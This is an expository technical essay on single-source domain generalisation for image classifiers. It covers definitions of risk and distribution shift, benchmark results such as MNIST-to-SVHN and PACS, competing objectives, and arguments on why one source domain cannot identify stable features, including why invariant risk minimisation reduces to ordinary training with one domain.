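# Single-source domain generalisation: how the setting is defined and what its results can show

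## Distributions, domains and what changes between training and test

Single-source domain generalisation is the problem of training a machine-learning model on data gathered in one way so that it also works on data gathered in other ways, none of which is used in training. Most research on the problem concerns image classifiers. In a standard example, a model is trained on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and tested on SVHN (Street View House Numbers), a collection of crops from Google Street View photographs. The labels in both are the digits 0 to 9, but a model trained only on MNIST classifies SVHN images poorly.

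Choi, Rodriguez and Young (2024), in *An In-Depth Analysis of Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation for Digit Classification*, measured the gap with a modified LeNet, a small convolutional network. They scaled every image to 28 by 28 pixels and converted the SVHN photographs of house numbers to greyscale to match MNIST. After training on MNIST, the network labelled 98.79% of MNIST test images correctly but only 23.74% of SVHN test images, where random guessing would give about 10%. The same architecture trained on SVHN reached 86.86% on SVHN test images, so about 63 of the 75 percentage points lost come from the change of data between training and test. The other 12 or so arise because house numbers are harder to read than MNIST digits.

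### Domains, loss and risk

A probability distribution describes how likely each possible observation is. For a classifier, an observation pairs an input $x$ (here an image) with a label $y$ (here a digit). *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf, 2013) defines a domain as a joint distribution over such pairs, and later surveys kept this definition. Researchers have only datasets drawn from these distributions, so in practice they treat MNIST as one domain and SVHN as another. The classifier is trained on data from the source domain, and target domains are used only for testing.

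A loss function $\ell$ assigns a number to each prediction according to how bad it is. The simplest, the 0–1 loss, is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of a model $h$ on a domain $P$ is its expected loss there:

$$R_P(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(h(x), y)]$$

Under the 0–1 loss, risk is the error rate. The network that Choi and colleagues trained on MNIST had an estimated risk of 0.012 on its source domain and 0.763 on SVHN.

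Since the distribution is unknown, training works with an average over the $n$ examples at hand. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the model that makes this average as small as possible:

$$\hat{h} = \arg\min_h \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(h(x_i), y_i)$$

For neural networks, the loss is usually cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Gradient descent can reduce cross-entropy step by step, but not the 0–1 loss. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is ordinary training, and papers on domain generalisation use it as the baseline that a new method has to beat.

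Practitioners check whether a model has merely memorised its training examples by measuring its accuracy on held-out source data. For an error rate $r$ measured on $m$ independent examples, the standard error is $\sqrt{r(1-r)/m}$. An error rate of 0.0121 on MNIST's 10,000 test images therefore has a standard error of about a tenth of a percentage point. Testing on a million more MNIST images would make the estimate of the risk on MNIST more precise, but it would not reduce the uncertainty about the risk on SVHN.

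The problem occurs with photographs as well as digits. In their survey *Domain Generalization*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) cite an experiment by Torralba and Efros in which a classifier that detected people scored 99.6% on held-out images from the dataset it was trained on, Caltech101, and 11.8% on another dataset, LabelMe.

To infer anything about the target from the source risk, one needs some further fact about how the two domains are related. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains*, set out a theorem by Ben-David and co-workers that makes the dependence explicit for classification with two labels. If $S$ is the source and $T$ the target, and $f_S$ and $f_T$ are the true labelling functions in each, then

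$$R_T(h) \le R_S(h) + 2\,d(S_X, T_X) + \min_{P \in \{S_X, T_X\}} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\,|f_S(x) - f_T(x)|$$

Here $S_X$ and $T_X$ are the distributions of the inputs alone, and $d$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same set of inputs. The last term measures disagreement between the labelling functions. Held-out accuracy gives information only about the first term.

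The bound is uninformative for the running example. In a version with two digits, say 1 and 7, the set of images whose outermost pixels are all pure black contains nearly every MNIST image and hardly any street photograph. So $d$ is close to 1 and the right-hand side is about 2 or more, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. Wang and colleagues note that total variation tends to be very large and is hard to estimate from samples. They also describe a later bound that uses a distance based only on differences the available classifiers can detect. Estimating that distance requires unlabelled inputs from the target, which single-source domain generalisation does not provide.

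No symmetric distance could fully explain the results. Total variation between MNIST and SVHN is the same in both directions, but accuracy rose from 23.74% to 57.07% when Choi and colleagues reversed the direction, training on SVHN and testing on MNIST. A plausible reason is that SVHN's street photographs vary so much in lighting and background that some resemble a plain white digit on black, whereas nothing in MNIST resembles a weathered door plate.

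### Three kinds of shift

A joint distribution factors in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(y \mid x)\,P(x) = P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$$

The usual names for distribution shifts describe which factor changes while its partner stays fixed.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation $P(y \mid x)$ does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Another example would be printing the MNIST digits on coloured paper, which changes the images but not their correct labels. Such a shift can still make a model less accurate. Muandet and colleagues point to misspecification. A model that cannot represent the true relation exactly learns an approximation that is good where the source inputs lie but can be poor elsewhere. A flexible network can also fail, because the training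 loss includes no coloured images and so does not directly constrain the network's output on them.

Label shift is a change in how often each label occurs while the appearance of each class, $P(x \mid y)$, stays the same. MNIST contains the ten digits in roughly equal numbers, but a collection of house numbers has a surplus of ones because numbering starts from 1 on almost every street. Such a shift can change the best prediction for an ambiguous image, even though $P(x \mid y)$ is unchanged. Suppose people writing a 1 and people writing a 7 are equally likely to produce a particular stroke. The probability that the stroke is a 1 is one half if the two digits are equally common, but three quarters if ones are three times as common as sevens.

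Concept shift is a change in $P(y \mid x)$ while the distribution of inputs stays the same. Many Europeans write the digit 1 with a long upstroke, and an American reader may read it as a 7. The same image then has different correct labels in the two places, so a model given only the image cannot label it correctly in both. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) links this kind of shift to classes whose meaning depends on a frame of reference.

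Real changes of dataset seldom involve only one kind of shift. Between MNIST and SVHN, the inputs change most visibly, in colour, background and typeface, but the label frequencies change too. The two distributions cannot settle whether the relation between image and label also changes, although people tend to assume it does not, because a 3 means three on paper and on a gatepost. Chen and Xia (2026) explain why in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. A conditional probability $P(y \mid x)$ is defined only for inputs that the distribution can produce. MNIST assigns no probability to a photograph of a door, so the "MNIST label" of such a photograph is arbitrary, and so is any average difference between MNIST and SVHN labels taken over photographs. The last term of the Ben-David bound is therefore undefined as well as unknown.

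In SVHN, for example, many crops show parts of neighbouring digits, and the label names the digit in the centre. A crop that shows 3, 7 and 1 side by side has the label 7. MNIST images hold one digit each, so they contain no evidence for or against the rule "name the one in the middle". It would be strange to call this rule a change in the labelling, or to say that the MNIST source data already determined it.

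Chen and Xia propose a replacement that stays well defined. Their method uses entropic optimal transport to pair source inputs with target inputs so that the pairs are close on average, then averages the difference between the label distributions within each pair. The result depends on how distance is measured, for example in raw pixels or in a network's internal representation. Computing it also requires labelled examples from both domains, so it can be used to analyse a shift after the fact but not in single-source training.

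### Features, augmentation and pretraining

A feature is any property of the input that a model can use. A stable feature keeps the same relation to the label in every domain under consideration. For digits, the shape of the stroke is a good candidate. A spurious feature predicts the label in the source but not in some target. In MNIST, a 1 usually contains less white than a 0, so the total amount of white in an image helps to tell them apart. In a street photograph, overall brightness depends on paint and weather. Held-out MNIST images have the same relation between white and digit as the training images, so a model that uses this relation gains accuracy on them.

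Whether a feature's relationship to the label is stable depends on the set of domains. For example, whether the loop is at the top or bottom distinguishes 9 from 6 in both MNIST and SVHN, but it would not if the target domains included upside-down images.

Augmentation means altering training inputs while keeping their labels. *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* (Heidari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses operations such as blur, random colour changes and contrast adjustments, and applies a fixed group of them to all the source images to form what it calls a surrogate domain, or pseudo-domain. Using an operation this way assumes that it doesn't change the correct label, which is true of recolouring a 6 but not of rotating it by 180 degrees, since that turns it into a 9.

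The backbone is the main part of the network, which turns an image into features that a final layer uses to predict the label. For digits it is often a small network trained from scratch, while for photographs it is usually a larger one, such as ResNet-18, that is trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, before it is trained on the source data. This earlier training is called pretraining, and it means the model has in effect learned from more than its one source.

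### From several sources to one

Research on domain generalisation began with a medical task that had several source domains. In *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*, Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2011) wanted to automate the sorting of blood cells. A machine called a flow cytometer records several properties of each cell, and an expert then marks which cells are lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell. Measurements differ between patients for biological and technical reasons, so each patient is a separate domain. The researchers treated these domains as draws from one overarching distribution and sought a predictor that would work on a new patient drawn from the same distribution.

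In the first paper on the subject, the method was trained on 10 patients and tested on 25 others. It misclassified 2.29% of the test patients' cells, compared with 2.32% for a single ordinary classifier fitted to the pooled training data. The margin was very small, so a simple baseline was already hard to beat. The predictor also had more information than in later set-ups, because it could use the new patient's whole unlabelled sample before labelling any cell in it.

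Blanchard and colleagues called their problem "learning marginal predictors". Muandet and colleagues, who worked on the same medical problem, introduced the name "domain generalization" in 2013. They looked for a transformation of the inputs that makes the source domains more alike while preserving the information the inputs carry about the label, assuming that $P(y \mid x)$ is stable across domains or varies smoothly with the distribution of inputs. Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues adopted the new name in a longer treatment, *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (2017), and noted that "task", "domain" and "environment" all referred to the same thing.

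Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, reduced the number of source domains to one. They contrasted their problem with domain adaptation, in which training may use data, usually unlabelled, from a known target. They argued that a robot's maker cannot collect images from every place and camera the robot will encounter. Access to the target does not guarantee success. When Choi and colleagues adapted their MNIST network with unlabelled SVHN images, accuracy on SVHN rose only from 23.74% to 32.92%.

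Volpi and colleagues trained on 10,000 MNIST images and tested on SVHN and three other digit collections. ERM reached 28.3% accuracy on SVHN, averaged over ten runs, and 78.9% on USPS, a set of handwritten digits from mail that looks much like MNIST. Their own method, which generates difficult variants of the source images during training, improved accuracy on SVHN but slightly lowered it on USPS. They attributed this to the method preparing the model for distant domains at the expense of near ones. They also trained networks to label the parts of computer-rendered street scenes, using a single condition, such as fog or night, as the source. They suggested that the setting might be called unsupervised domain generalisation because training uses no domain labels.

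Qiao, Zhao and Peng (2020) replaced that name with the one now in use in *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization*. They distinguished the problem from domain adaptation, which uses data from the target, and from domain generalisation as then practised, which relied on several sources. They kept the 10,000 MNIST images and the four digit targets, and reported 27.83% on SVHN for ERM against 42.55% for their method. Heidari and colleagues (2026) define the problem in essentially the same way, with one labelled source and no access to the target during training. As Zhou and colleagues point out, a single-source method that needs no domain labels can also run on a mixture of sources, and many papers test the same method in both settings.

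## What the setting requires of a model

### The formal definition

In single-source domain generalisation, a learner receives one labelled sample from a source domain $P_S$:

$$D_S = \{(x_i, y_i)\}_{i=1}^{n}, \qquad (x_i, y_i) \sim P_S$$

The learner has to produce a classifier $h: \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{Y}$, a fixed rule that assigns a label to any input, from this sample. The experimenter then measures the risk of $h$ on one or more target domains $T_1, \dots, T_k$, each with a joint distribution different from $P_S$. All domains share the label set $\mathcal{Y}$, and no target data may influence $h$, either during training or when choosing among trained models.

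The condition on labels rules out some datasets. *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization* (Efthymiadis, Tolias and Chum, 2024) rejected iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from 323 camera traps, because each camera records only a tiny fraction of the species. A model trained on one camera's pictures would never learn most of the labels in the test. Zhou and colleagues count tasks with changing labels as domain generalisation, but call them "heterogeneous".

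The condition on selection matters because researchers usually train many versions of a model and keep one. If they keep the version that scores best on SVHN, they have used the SVHN labels to choose $h$, even though no training step used them. Efthymiadis and colleagues call this malpractice. They also point out that formal definitions leave out the assumption that people can still recognise the objects in the target images. Without it, a domain in which every picture of a 3 has the label 8 would count as a target, because the definitions only require a target to differ from the source.

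### Three objectives

Papers state the goal of the setting in three ways that are not equivalent. Wang and colleagues and Heidari and colleagues define it as low risk on a single unknown target $T$:

$$\min_h R_T(h)$$

A learner cannot carry out this minimisation, because the best $h$ depends on $T$. The formula is a way to evaluate a classifier once the target is known.

Enomoto (2025), in *Pseudo Multi-Source Domain Generalization*, instead takes an average over a set of possible targets $\mathcal{T}$:

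$$\min_h \mathbb{E}_{T \in \mathcal{T}}\,[R_T(h)]$$

The method of Volpi and colleagues comes from a worst-case objective, which covers every distribution $Q$ within a distance $\rho$ of the source:

$$\min_h \; \sup_{Q:\, D(Q, P_S) \le \rho} R_Q(h)$$

Here $D$ is a measure of distance between distributions, and the supremum is the highest risk over all distributions in this range. For neural networks, training methods can only approximate the solution.

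The three objectives can favour different models. Suppose model A labels 90% of images correctly on one target and 30% on another, while model B scores 62% and 58%. Both average 60%, but B does better on its worst target. A user who will only use the model on the first target should choose A, which is 28 points better there.

Real results show the same conflict. In *Adversarial Bayesian Augmentation for Single-Source Domain Generalization*, Cheng, Gokhale and Yang (2023) trained and tested digit classifiers using Volpi and colleagues' set-up, which has four targets. MNIST-M blends MNIST digits with patches of colour, and SYN contains computer-generated digits. The table compares ERM with AugMix, an augmentation method that blends several randomly altered copies of each image. The last two rows are calculated from the paper's figures.

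| Accuracy (%) | ERM | AugMix |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-M | 58.87 | 53.36 |
| SVHN | 33.41 | 25.96 |
| SYN | 42.43 | 42.90 |
| USPS | 79.27 | 96.12 |
| Average of all four | 53.50 | 54.59 |
| Lowest of the four | 33.41 | 25.96 |
| Average without USPS | 44.90 | 40.74 |

AugMix has the higher average and the lower minimum. Papers often fail to distinguish clearly between average and worst-case performance. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization*, aim for a model that performs well on "all unseen target domains", which sounds like a worst-case goal, but they score their method by average accuracy.

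The lowest score on a list of targets also differs from the worst-case risk in the formula. The list contains only datasets that somebody happened to assemble. The formula covers every distribution within $\rho$ of MNIST, including ones that no user will ever meet, and leaves out SVHN if it lies further away than that.

The choice of $D$ matters as well. Let $D$ be total variation between joint distributions, and let the loss be the 0–1 loss. The worst $Q$ then takes a share $\rho$ of the examples that $h$ labels correctly and replaces them with examples that $h$ gets wrong, so

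$$\sup_{Q:\, D(Q,P_S) \le \rho} R_Q(h) = \min\{1,\; R_S(h) + \rho\}$$

As long as the sum stays below 1, the model with the lowest source risk also has the lowest worst-case risk, so the objective adds nothing to ordinary training. A distance that measures how far images have to move, such as the Wasserstein distance, can rank models differently, because the worst-case risk is then higher for a model whose mistakes lie close to the source images.

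### What the average is an average over

An expectation over targets requires a probability for each one, but Enomoto's definition gives only the set of targets. In practice, researchers weight the targets in a benchmark equally. If the first target in the example of A and B has weight $w$, then A scores $30 + 60w$ and B scores $58 + 4w$. They tie at 60 only when $w = 1/2$, and otherwise the model that scores higher depends on which target has more weight.

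On the digits benchmark, AugMix beats ERM on average only because of its score on USPS. Without USPS, ERM leads by four points. If the benchmark had a second collection of scanned mail, AugMix's lead would grow even though neither model had changed. An equal-weight average therefore measures performance on a particular list of test sets, and a reader who expects a different mixture of conditions has to reweight the separate scores.

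The theory of domain generalisation gives the average a firmer meaning by assuming, as Blanchard and colleagues did, that all domains are draws from one overarching distribution. Wang and colleagues call it a "hyper-distribution" $\mathcal{P}$, and the average risk is then the expected error on the next domain drawn:

$$\mathcal{E}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{P \sim \mathcal{P}}\,[R_P(h)]$$

Treating domains as random draws from a population makes sense for blood samples, since a clinic sees a stream of patients. It is much less natural for digits, since nobody has described a population of image collections from which MNIST, SVHN and USPS are random draws.

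Even where a hyper-distribution is plausible, one source gives little information about it, just as a single observation gives no estimate of spread. Wang and colleagues bound the error in estimating $\mathcal{E}(h)$ from $M$ domains with $n$ examples each, for predictors that also take the distribution of inputs into account. Some terms in the bound shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$ regardless of $n$, so when $M = 1$, a larger source sample does not reduce them.

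Many papers also average over sources. PACS, a widely used collection, contains pictures of seven kinds of object in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. In *Improved Test-Time Adaptation for Domain Generalization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained on each style in turn and tested on the other three, giving twelve pairs of source and target. VREx averaged 65.5% over the twelve pairs and ERM 65.0%. On the hardest pair for both methods, from photographs to cartoons, VREx scored 37.7% and ERM 44.7%. Each average combines scores from models trained on four different sources, so it measures a training procedure, whereas all three objectives concern a single model.

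### Neighbouring settings

Several other research problems also involve a change between training and test. They differ mainly in the information they allow.

| Setting | Labelled training data | Information about the test |
|---|---|---|
| Single-source domain generalisation | One source | None |
| Multi-source domain generalisation | Several sources, often with domain labels | None |
| Domain adaptation | One or more sources | Inputs from a known target, sometimes with labels |
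| Adversarial robustness | One source | The kind and size of change an attacker may make |
| Test-time adaptation | One or more sources | Unlabelled test inputs as they arrive |

In multi-source domain generalisation, the learner still cannot see the target domains, but it can compare sources. With labelled data from both MNIST and SVHN, it could discover that the total amount of white is a spurious feature, which it could not learn from MNIST alone. Some multi-source algorithms need domain labels to make such comparisons, and Enomoto runs them on a single source by altering the data to create pseudo-domains. The algorithms can then find only the differences that those alterations introduce.

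Adversarial robustness resembles the worst-case objective, but the attacker alters each source image separately and within a fixed limit:

$$\min_h \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_S}\Big[\max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} \ell(h(x+\epsilon), y)\Big]$$

The limit on how much each image can change is usually so small that a person would hardly notice the difference, whereas going from a scanned digit to a street photograph changes nearly every pixel. A set of distributions defined by the average distance that images move is broader, because it allows some images to change a lot if others change little.

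Domain generalisation and adversarial robustness share techniques. Heidari and colleagues, for example, add a penalty to their training loss for predictions that change under small perturbations. However, success at one problem does not guarantee success at the other. Cheng and colleagues tested AdvBNN, an adversarially trained network whose weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers, on four image collections. Its average target accuracy was lower than that of empirical risk minimisation (ERM) on all four. The digit results varied by target, with AdvBNN scoring 11 points above ERM on SVHN and 33 points below it on USPS. Because AdvBNN differs from ERM in both its probabilistic weights and its adversarial training, it is unclear from this comparison which of them caused the losses.

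### Methods that learn from test images

Test-time adaptation is the hardest of these settings to separate from single-source domain generalisation, because a method can meet the requirements throughout training and then update the model during testing. ITTA, a method by Chen and colleagues, inserts a small set of new parameters after each of the four blocks of a ResNet-18. For each batch of test images, ITTA adjusts these parameters so that the network's features for an image and for an altered version of it agree, before predicting the labels. It uses no target labels and does not change the original weights.

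Chen and colleagues present ITTA's results as single-source domain generalisation, with an average of 68.4% on PACS against 65.0% for ERM. Efthymiadis and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both list ITTA in their tables of single-source results, alongside methods that keep the model fixed during testing. However, Zhou and colleagues describe testing as taking place "without any form of adaptation" and classify test-time training as a separate setting with limited access to target inputs. Wang and colleagues see test-time training as a bridge between domain adaptation and domain generalisation.

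ITTA falls outside the setting as defined above, because the classifier must be a fixed function of one input, and ITTA's prediction for an image also depends on other target images it has processed. The advantage from this extra information seems modest. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on PACS with three sources, ITTA reached 83.8% with test-time updates and 82.8% without them, while the baseline it builds on scored 81.4%. The updates could account for a different share of the gain over the baseline with only one source.

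A model with frozen weights can still violate the definition if its prediction for one test image depends on others. The predictor of Heidari and colleagues takes in an image together with a "prompt", a summary that a second network computes from a batch of images from the same domain. If the batch comes from the target, the prediction for one image depends on the rest of the batch, as in the blood-cell predictor of Blanchard and colleagues, even though no parameter changes. Efthymiadis and colleagues extract an edge map from each test image and combine the network's predictions for the map and the image. This extra computation is allowed because the result depends only on that image.

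### One source or several without labels

Camelyon17 is a collection of microscope images of tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to decide whether the centre of each image contains tumour. The slides differ in colour because the hospitals stain them differently. Cheng and colleagues state that they study the "strict" setting, with only one source domain. But for Camelyon17 they pool the images from three hospitals, discard the record of which hospital each image came from, and call the result the single source domain. The other two hospitals are the targets. Efthymiadis and colleagues used the same arrangement, so their results are comparable with the earlier ones.

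Other researchers train on one hospital at a time. *Single Domain Generalization via Normalised Cross-correlation Based Convolutions* (2023) notes that Camelyon17 is usually a multi-source benchmark, and attributes ERM's poor results when trained on a single hospital to variation in stain colour. In *MorphGen* (2025), ERM scores between 53.8 and 72.8 depending on the training hospital, and averages 62.4. Cheng and colleagues report an average of 86.42% for ERM trained on the three pooled hospitals.

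Pooling cannot be credited with the whole 24-point difference, because the two experiments also used different test hospitals. Image processing also affects accuracy. In the *MorphGen* experiments, a standard correction for stain colour raised the one-hospital average from 62.4 to 73.3. But there is a clear reason for pooling to help. If a shade of purple is associated with tumour in one hospital but not in the other two, a model trained on the pooled data makes errors when it relies on that shade, and ERM will reduce that reliance even without hospital labels.

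The formal definition does not forbid pooling. If three hospitals have distributions $P_1$, $P_2$ and $P_3$ and contribute shares $\pi_1$, $\pi_2$ and $\pi_3$ of the images, the pool is a sample from

$$P_S = \pi_1 P_1 + \pi_2 P_2 + \pi_3 P_3$$

A mixture of several domains is also a joint distribution, and therefore a domain. Nearly every dataset can likewise be divided into several domains, because its parts have different distributions. MNIST, for example, combines digits written by employees of the US Census Bureau with digits written by high-school students.

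ImageNet shows how much the number of domains in a dataset depends on convention. Enomoto gives it as an example of a single-domain dataset, although its photographs come from many cameras and places. Cheng and colleagues took both a source and a target domain from it. Their Living17 experiment used 17 broad classes of ImageNet animals, such as dogs. They trained on two kinds within each class, for instance Labradors and huskies, and tested on two others. ERM's accuracy fell from 95.84% on the source kinds to 70.97% on the new ones. NICO++, another collection of ordinary photographs, comes divided into six contexts, including grass, water, autumn and dim light, and Efthymiadis and colleagues treat each context as a domain.

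"Single" can mean that the data are homogeneous or that they have no domain labels. Zhou and colleagues define it by homogeneity, so the training data must come from one domain. They note that single-source methods can also run on mixed data, but that does not make mixed data a single source. Wang and colleagues do not require the data to be homogeneous. When they discuss pooling, they count $M$ domains of $n$ examples each as one domain of $Mn$ examples, which generally makes their error bound larger. Counted this way, a source is single because the learner does not know how the data divide into domains.

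Homogeneity is the better criterion for judging results, though it is a matter of degree. The setting is difficult because the model has never seen the kind of variation that separates source from target. A model trained on data from three hospitals has seen variation between hospitals, even if the examples aren't labelled by hospital, unlike a model trained on data from one. Similarly, ImageNet is a reasonable single source when the targets are sketches, but a doubtful one when they are photographs in dim light, because it already contains many of those. Pretraining also makes it harder to count the domains a model has seen. Efthymiadis and colleagues use only photographs as the source in PACS, on the grounds that a network pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on sketches has seen two domains.

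## Why data from one source cannot settle the answer alone

A model trained on one kind of data often has several features to choose from, all of them useful in the source. Source data cannot determine which of these features will still work elsewhere, however many examples there are. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, calls the general problem unsolvable without assumptions about the task. The argument for this view rests on three premises:

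1. The source examples are the learner's only information about the targets.
2. Two targets that require opposite answers for the same inputs are both possible.
3. Among classifiers that fit the source equally well, training does not favour the one that suits the actual target.

If the source data is the only information and both targets are possible, no classifier is guaranteed to do better than guessing. If training also does not favour any of the classifiers that fit the source data, accuracy on the target will be no better than guessing even on average.

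### Two features that agree in the source

Suppose every image shows a 0 or a 1 in red or green ink. Let $x_1$ be the shape and $x_2$ the colour (0 for red, 1 for green). In the source, both features always equal the label, and each label applies to half the images. In target A, shape still equals the label but colour is reversed. In target B, colour still equals the label but shape is reversed. The table lists the pair $(x_1, x_2)$ for each label.

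| | Label 0 | Label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Target A | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Target B | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

The two targets contain the same inputs in the same proportions, but with opposite labels. Any answer that is right in one is therefore wrong in the other. To cover rules that answer at random, let $p$ be the probability that a rule gives the label 1 to the input (1, 0), and $q$ the probability that it gives the label 1 to (0, 1). Then

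$$R_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) + \tfrac{1}{2}q, \qquad R_B = \tfrac{1}{2}p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q), \qquad R_A + R_B = 1$$

Since the two errors sum to 1, the larger is at least one half. More source images would not help, because they would all be copies of (0, 0) or (1, 1), which do not constrain $p$ or $q$.

Four deterministic rules fit the source perfectly. Predicting from shape gives an error of 0 on A and 1 on B, and predicting from colour gives the reverse. The third rule predicts 1 only when both features are 1, and the fourth predicts 1 when at least one of them is. Both have an error of one half on each target. Choosing between shape and colour by a fair coin toss also gives an expected error of one half on each target.

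The figure of one half depends on balanced classes. If 90% of the images in every domain had the label 1, the rule "answer 1 when at least one feature is 1" would have an error of 10% on both targets. The error would be low because of the label frequencies, even though the rule does not identify which feature is reliable.

### Sources in which the features disagree

Real sources usually contain some images in which the two features disagree, but Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) showed in *ZIN* that such cases do not necessarily reveal which feature to trust. Their example pools two domains in equal shares and discards the record of which domain each observation came from. The label $Y$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and two binary features match it as follows.

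| | $X_2$ matches the label | $X_2$ does not |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ matches the label | 0.6375 | 0.1125 |
| $X_1$ does not | 0.2125 | 0.0375 |

Overall, $X_1$ matches the label 75% of the time and $X_2$ 85% of the time. When they disagree, $X_2$ is right about 65% of the time, so ERM follows $X_2$.

Two different processes produce exactly these probabilities:

- $X_1$ is a fair coin toss, and the label copies it with probability 0.75. $X_2$ then copies the label with probability 0.8 in one domain and 0.9 in the other. Here $X_1$ is stable and $X_2$ is spurious.
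- $X_2$ is a fair coin toss, and the label copies it with probability 0.85. $X_1$ then copies the label with probability 0.8 in one domain and 0.7 in the other. Here $X_2$ is stable and $X_1$ is spurious.

Averaged over the domains, both processes give a probability of $0.75 \times 0.85 = 0.6375$ that both features match the label, and the other three entries agree too. The pooled data therefore cannot show which feature is stable. Suppose that the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time in a new domain. If $X_1$ is the stable feature, following $X_1$ gives 75% accuracy and following $X_2$ gives 10%. If $X_2$ is the stable feature, following $X_1$ gives 10% and following $X_2$ gives 85%.

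Domain labels would resolve the question. If $X_1$ is stable, its match rate is 75% in both domains, while the match rate of $X_2$ changes from 80% to 90%. Labels would not help with a homogeneous source, because it has no separate domains to compare.

Lin and colleagues also proved a general theorem. They count the direct causes of the label as its stable features, because the probability of the label given its causes stays the same when other parts of the process change. For essentially any distribution that such a process generates, they showed that another process generates the same distribution with a different set of stable features, including at least one that was spurious before. The chain rule of probability suggests why:

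$$P(x_1,x_2,y) = P(x_1)\,P(y \mid x_1)\,P(x_2 \mid x_1,y) = P(x_2)\,P(y \mid x_2)\,P(x_1 \mid x_2,y)$$

A natural reading of one factorisation is that $x_1$ causes the label, and of the other that $x_2$ does. The theorem implies only that the distribution fits both readings, not that they are equally plausible.

Reducing the number of candidate classifiers does not solve the problem by itself. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that knows the correct label of every input in one finite region and has to work out the rule everywhere else, which resembles having a single source. Given any three different classifiers with two possible labels, at least two agree on each input, so if there are infinitely many inputs, some pair agrees on infinitely many of them. A learner trained only on a region made up of those inputs cannot tell the pair apart,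 however large the region is.

This result assumes harsher conditions than are usual in practice, because someone chooses the training region to be as unhelpful as possible and success means getting every input right. But it shows that a guarantee has to depend on how the training region relates to the rest of the inputs, as well as on how many classifiers are under consideration.

### Why invariance is an empty requirement with one domain

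Many multi-source methods look for features whose relation to the label is the same in every training domain. The best-known is invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, introduced with an example about cows and camels. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on green pasture and 90% in another's, the link between cows and green varies, and a learner can discard it. IRM splits the model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns an input into features, and a classifier $w$ on top of it. It minimises the total risk over the training domains, subject to the constraint that the same $w$ is optimal in every one of them:

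$$w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_{P_e}(\bar w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for every training domain } P_e$$

With one domain, every representation satisfies this constraint. For any $\Phi$, even one that keeps only the colour of the ink, the best classifier $w$ on the source satisfies it, because there is no other domain in which $w$ could fail to be optimal. The method then only chooses $\Phi$ and $w$ to minimise source risk, which is ordinary training.

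The practical version of IRM replaces the constraint with a penalty that measures whether rescaling the model's output would reduce the loss in each domain. At a minimum of the source loss, rescaling cannot reduce it further, so the penalty is zero. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) discusses related methods that penalise the variance of the risk across domains. With one source domain there is only one risk, so its variance is zero and these methods also reduce to ERM. VREx, one of these methods, scored seven points below ERM on the PACS cartoons. Unless the experimenters divided the source photographs into several domains, that gap must have another cause, such as different settings or chance variation between training runs.

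Dataset makers sometimes discard the information that IRM needs. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the handwriting in MNIST came from different writers under different conditions, and that the dataset's makers shuffled it so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. Shuffling made held-out accuracy a better estimate of the risk on MNIST, but it hid which features stay stable from one writer to another.

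Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, distinguish conditions that are necessary for success on all domains from conditions that are sufficient. In their framework, a successful classifier must be optimal on every training domain. All four rules in the shape-and-colour example meet this condition. It would also be sufficient if, for example, the training domains covered every combination of stable and spurious features, but the source in the example contains only two of the four combinations. Vuong and colleagues note that a learner with few training domains cannot verify the sufficient conditions.

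### How many domains would be enough

Rosenfeld and colleagues worked out exactly how many domains IRM needs for linear models. In their model, each input is a linear mixture of stable features and $d_e$ other features. The stable features have the same distribution given the label in every domain, while the mean of the other features given the label varies between domains. All features are Gaussian, and the learner has unlimited data from $E$ domains and knows which domain each example comes from.

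Let $E$ be the number of training domains and $d_e$ the number of changing features. If $E > d_e$, then apart from degenerate cases, every useful linear representation that satisfies the IRM constraint uses none of the changing features. If $E \le d_e$ and the averages in the training domains are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the constraint while using $d_e + 1 - E$ independent combinations of the changing features. IRM selects this representation over the best classifier based on stable features alone because its training risk is lower. With a single training domain, the representation can use all $d_e$ changing features. Excluding them therefore requires at least two domains when there is one changing feature, and at least 101 when there are a hundred.

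Arjovsky and colleagues had earlier given roughly $d - r + d/r$ as a sufficient number of domains, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions and $r$ is the rank of the representation. For MNIST images with 784 pixels and a representation of rank 10, that is about 852 domains.

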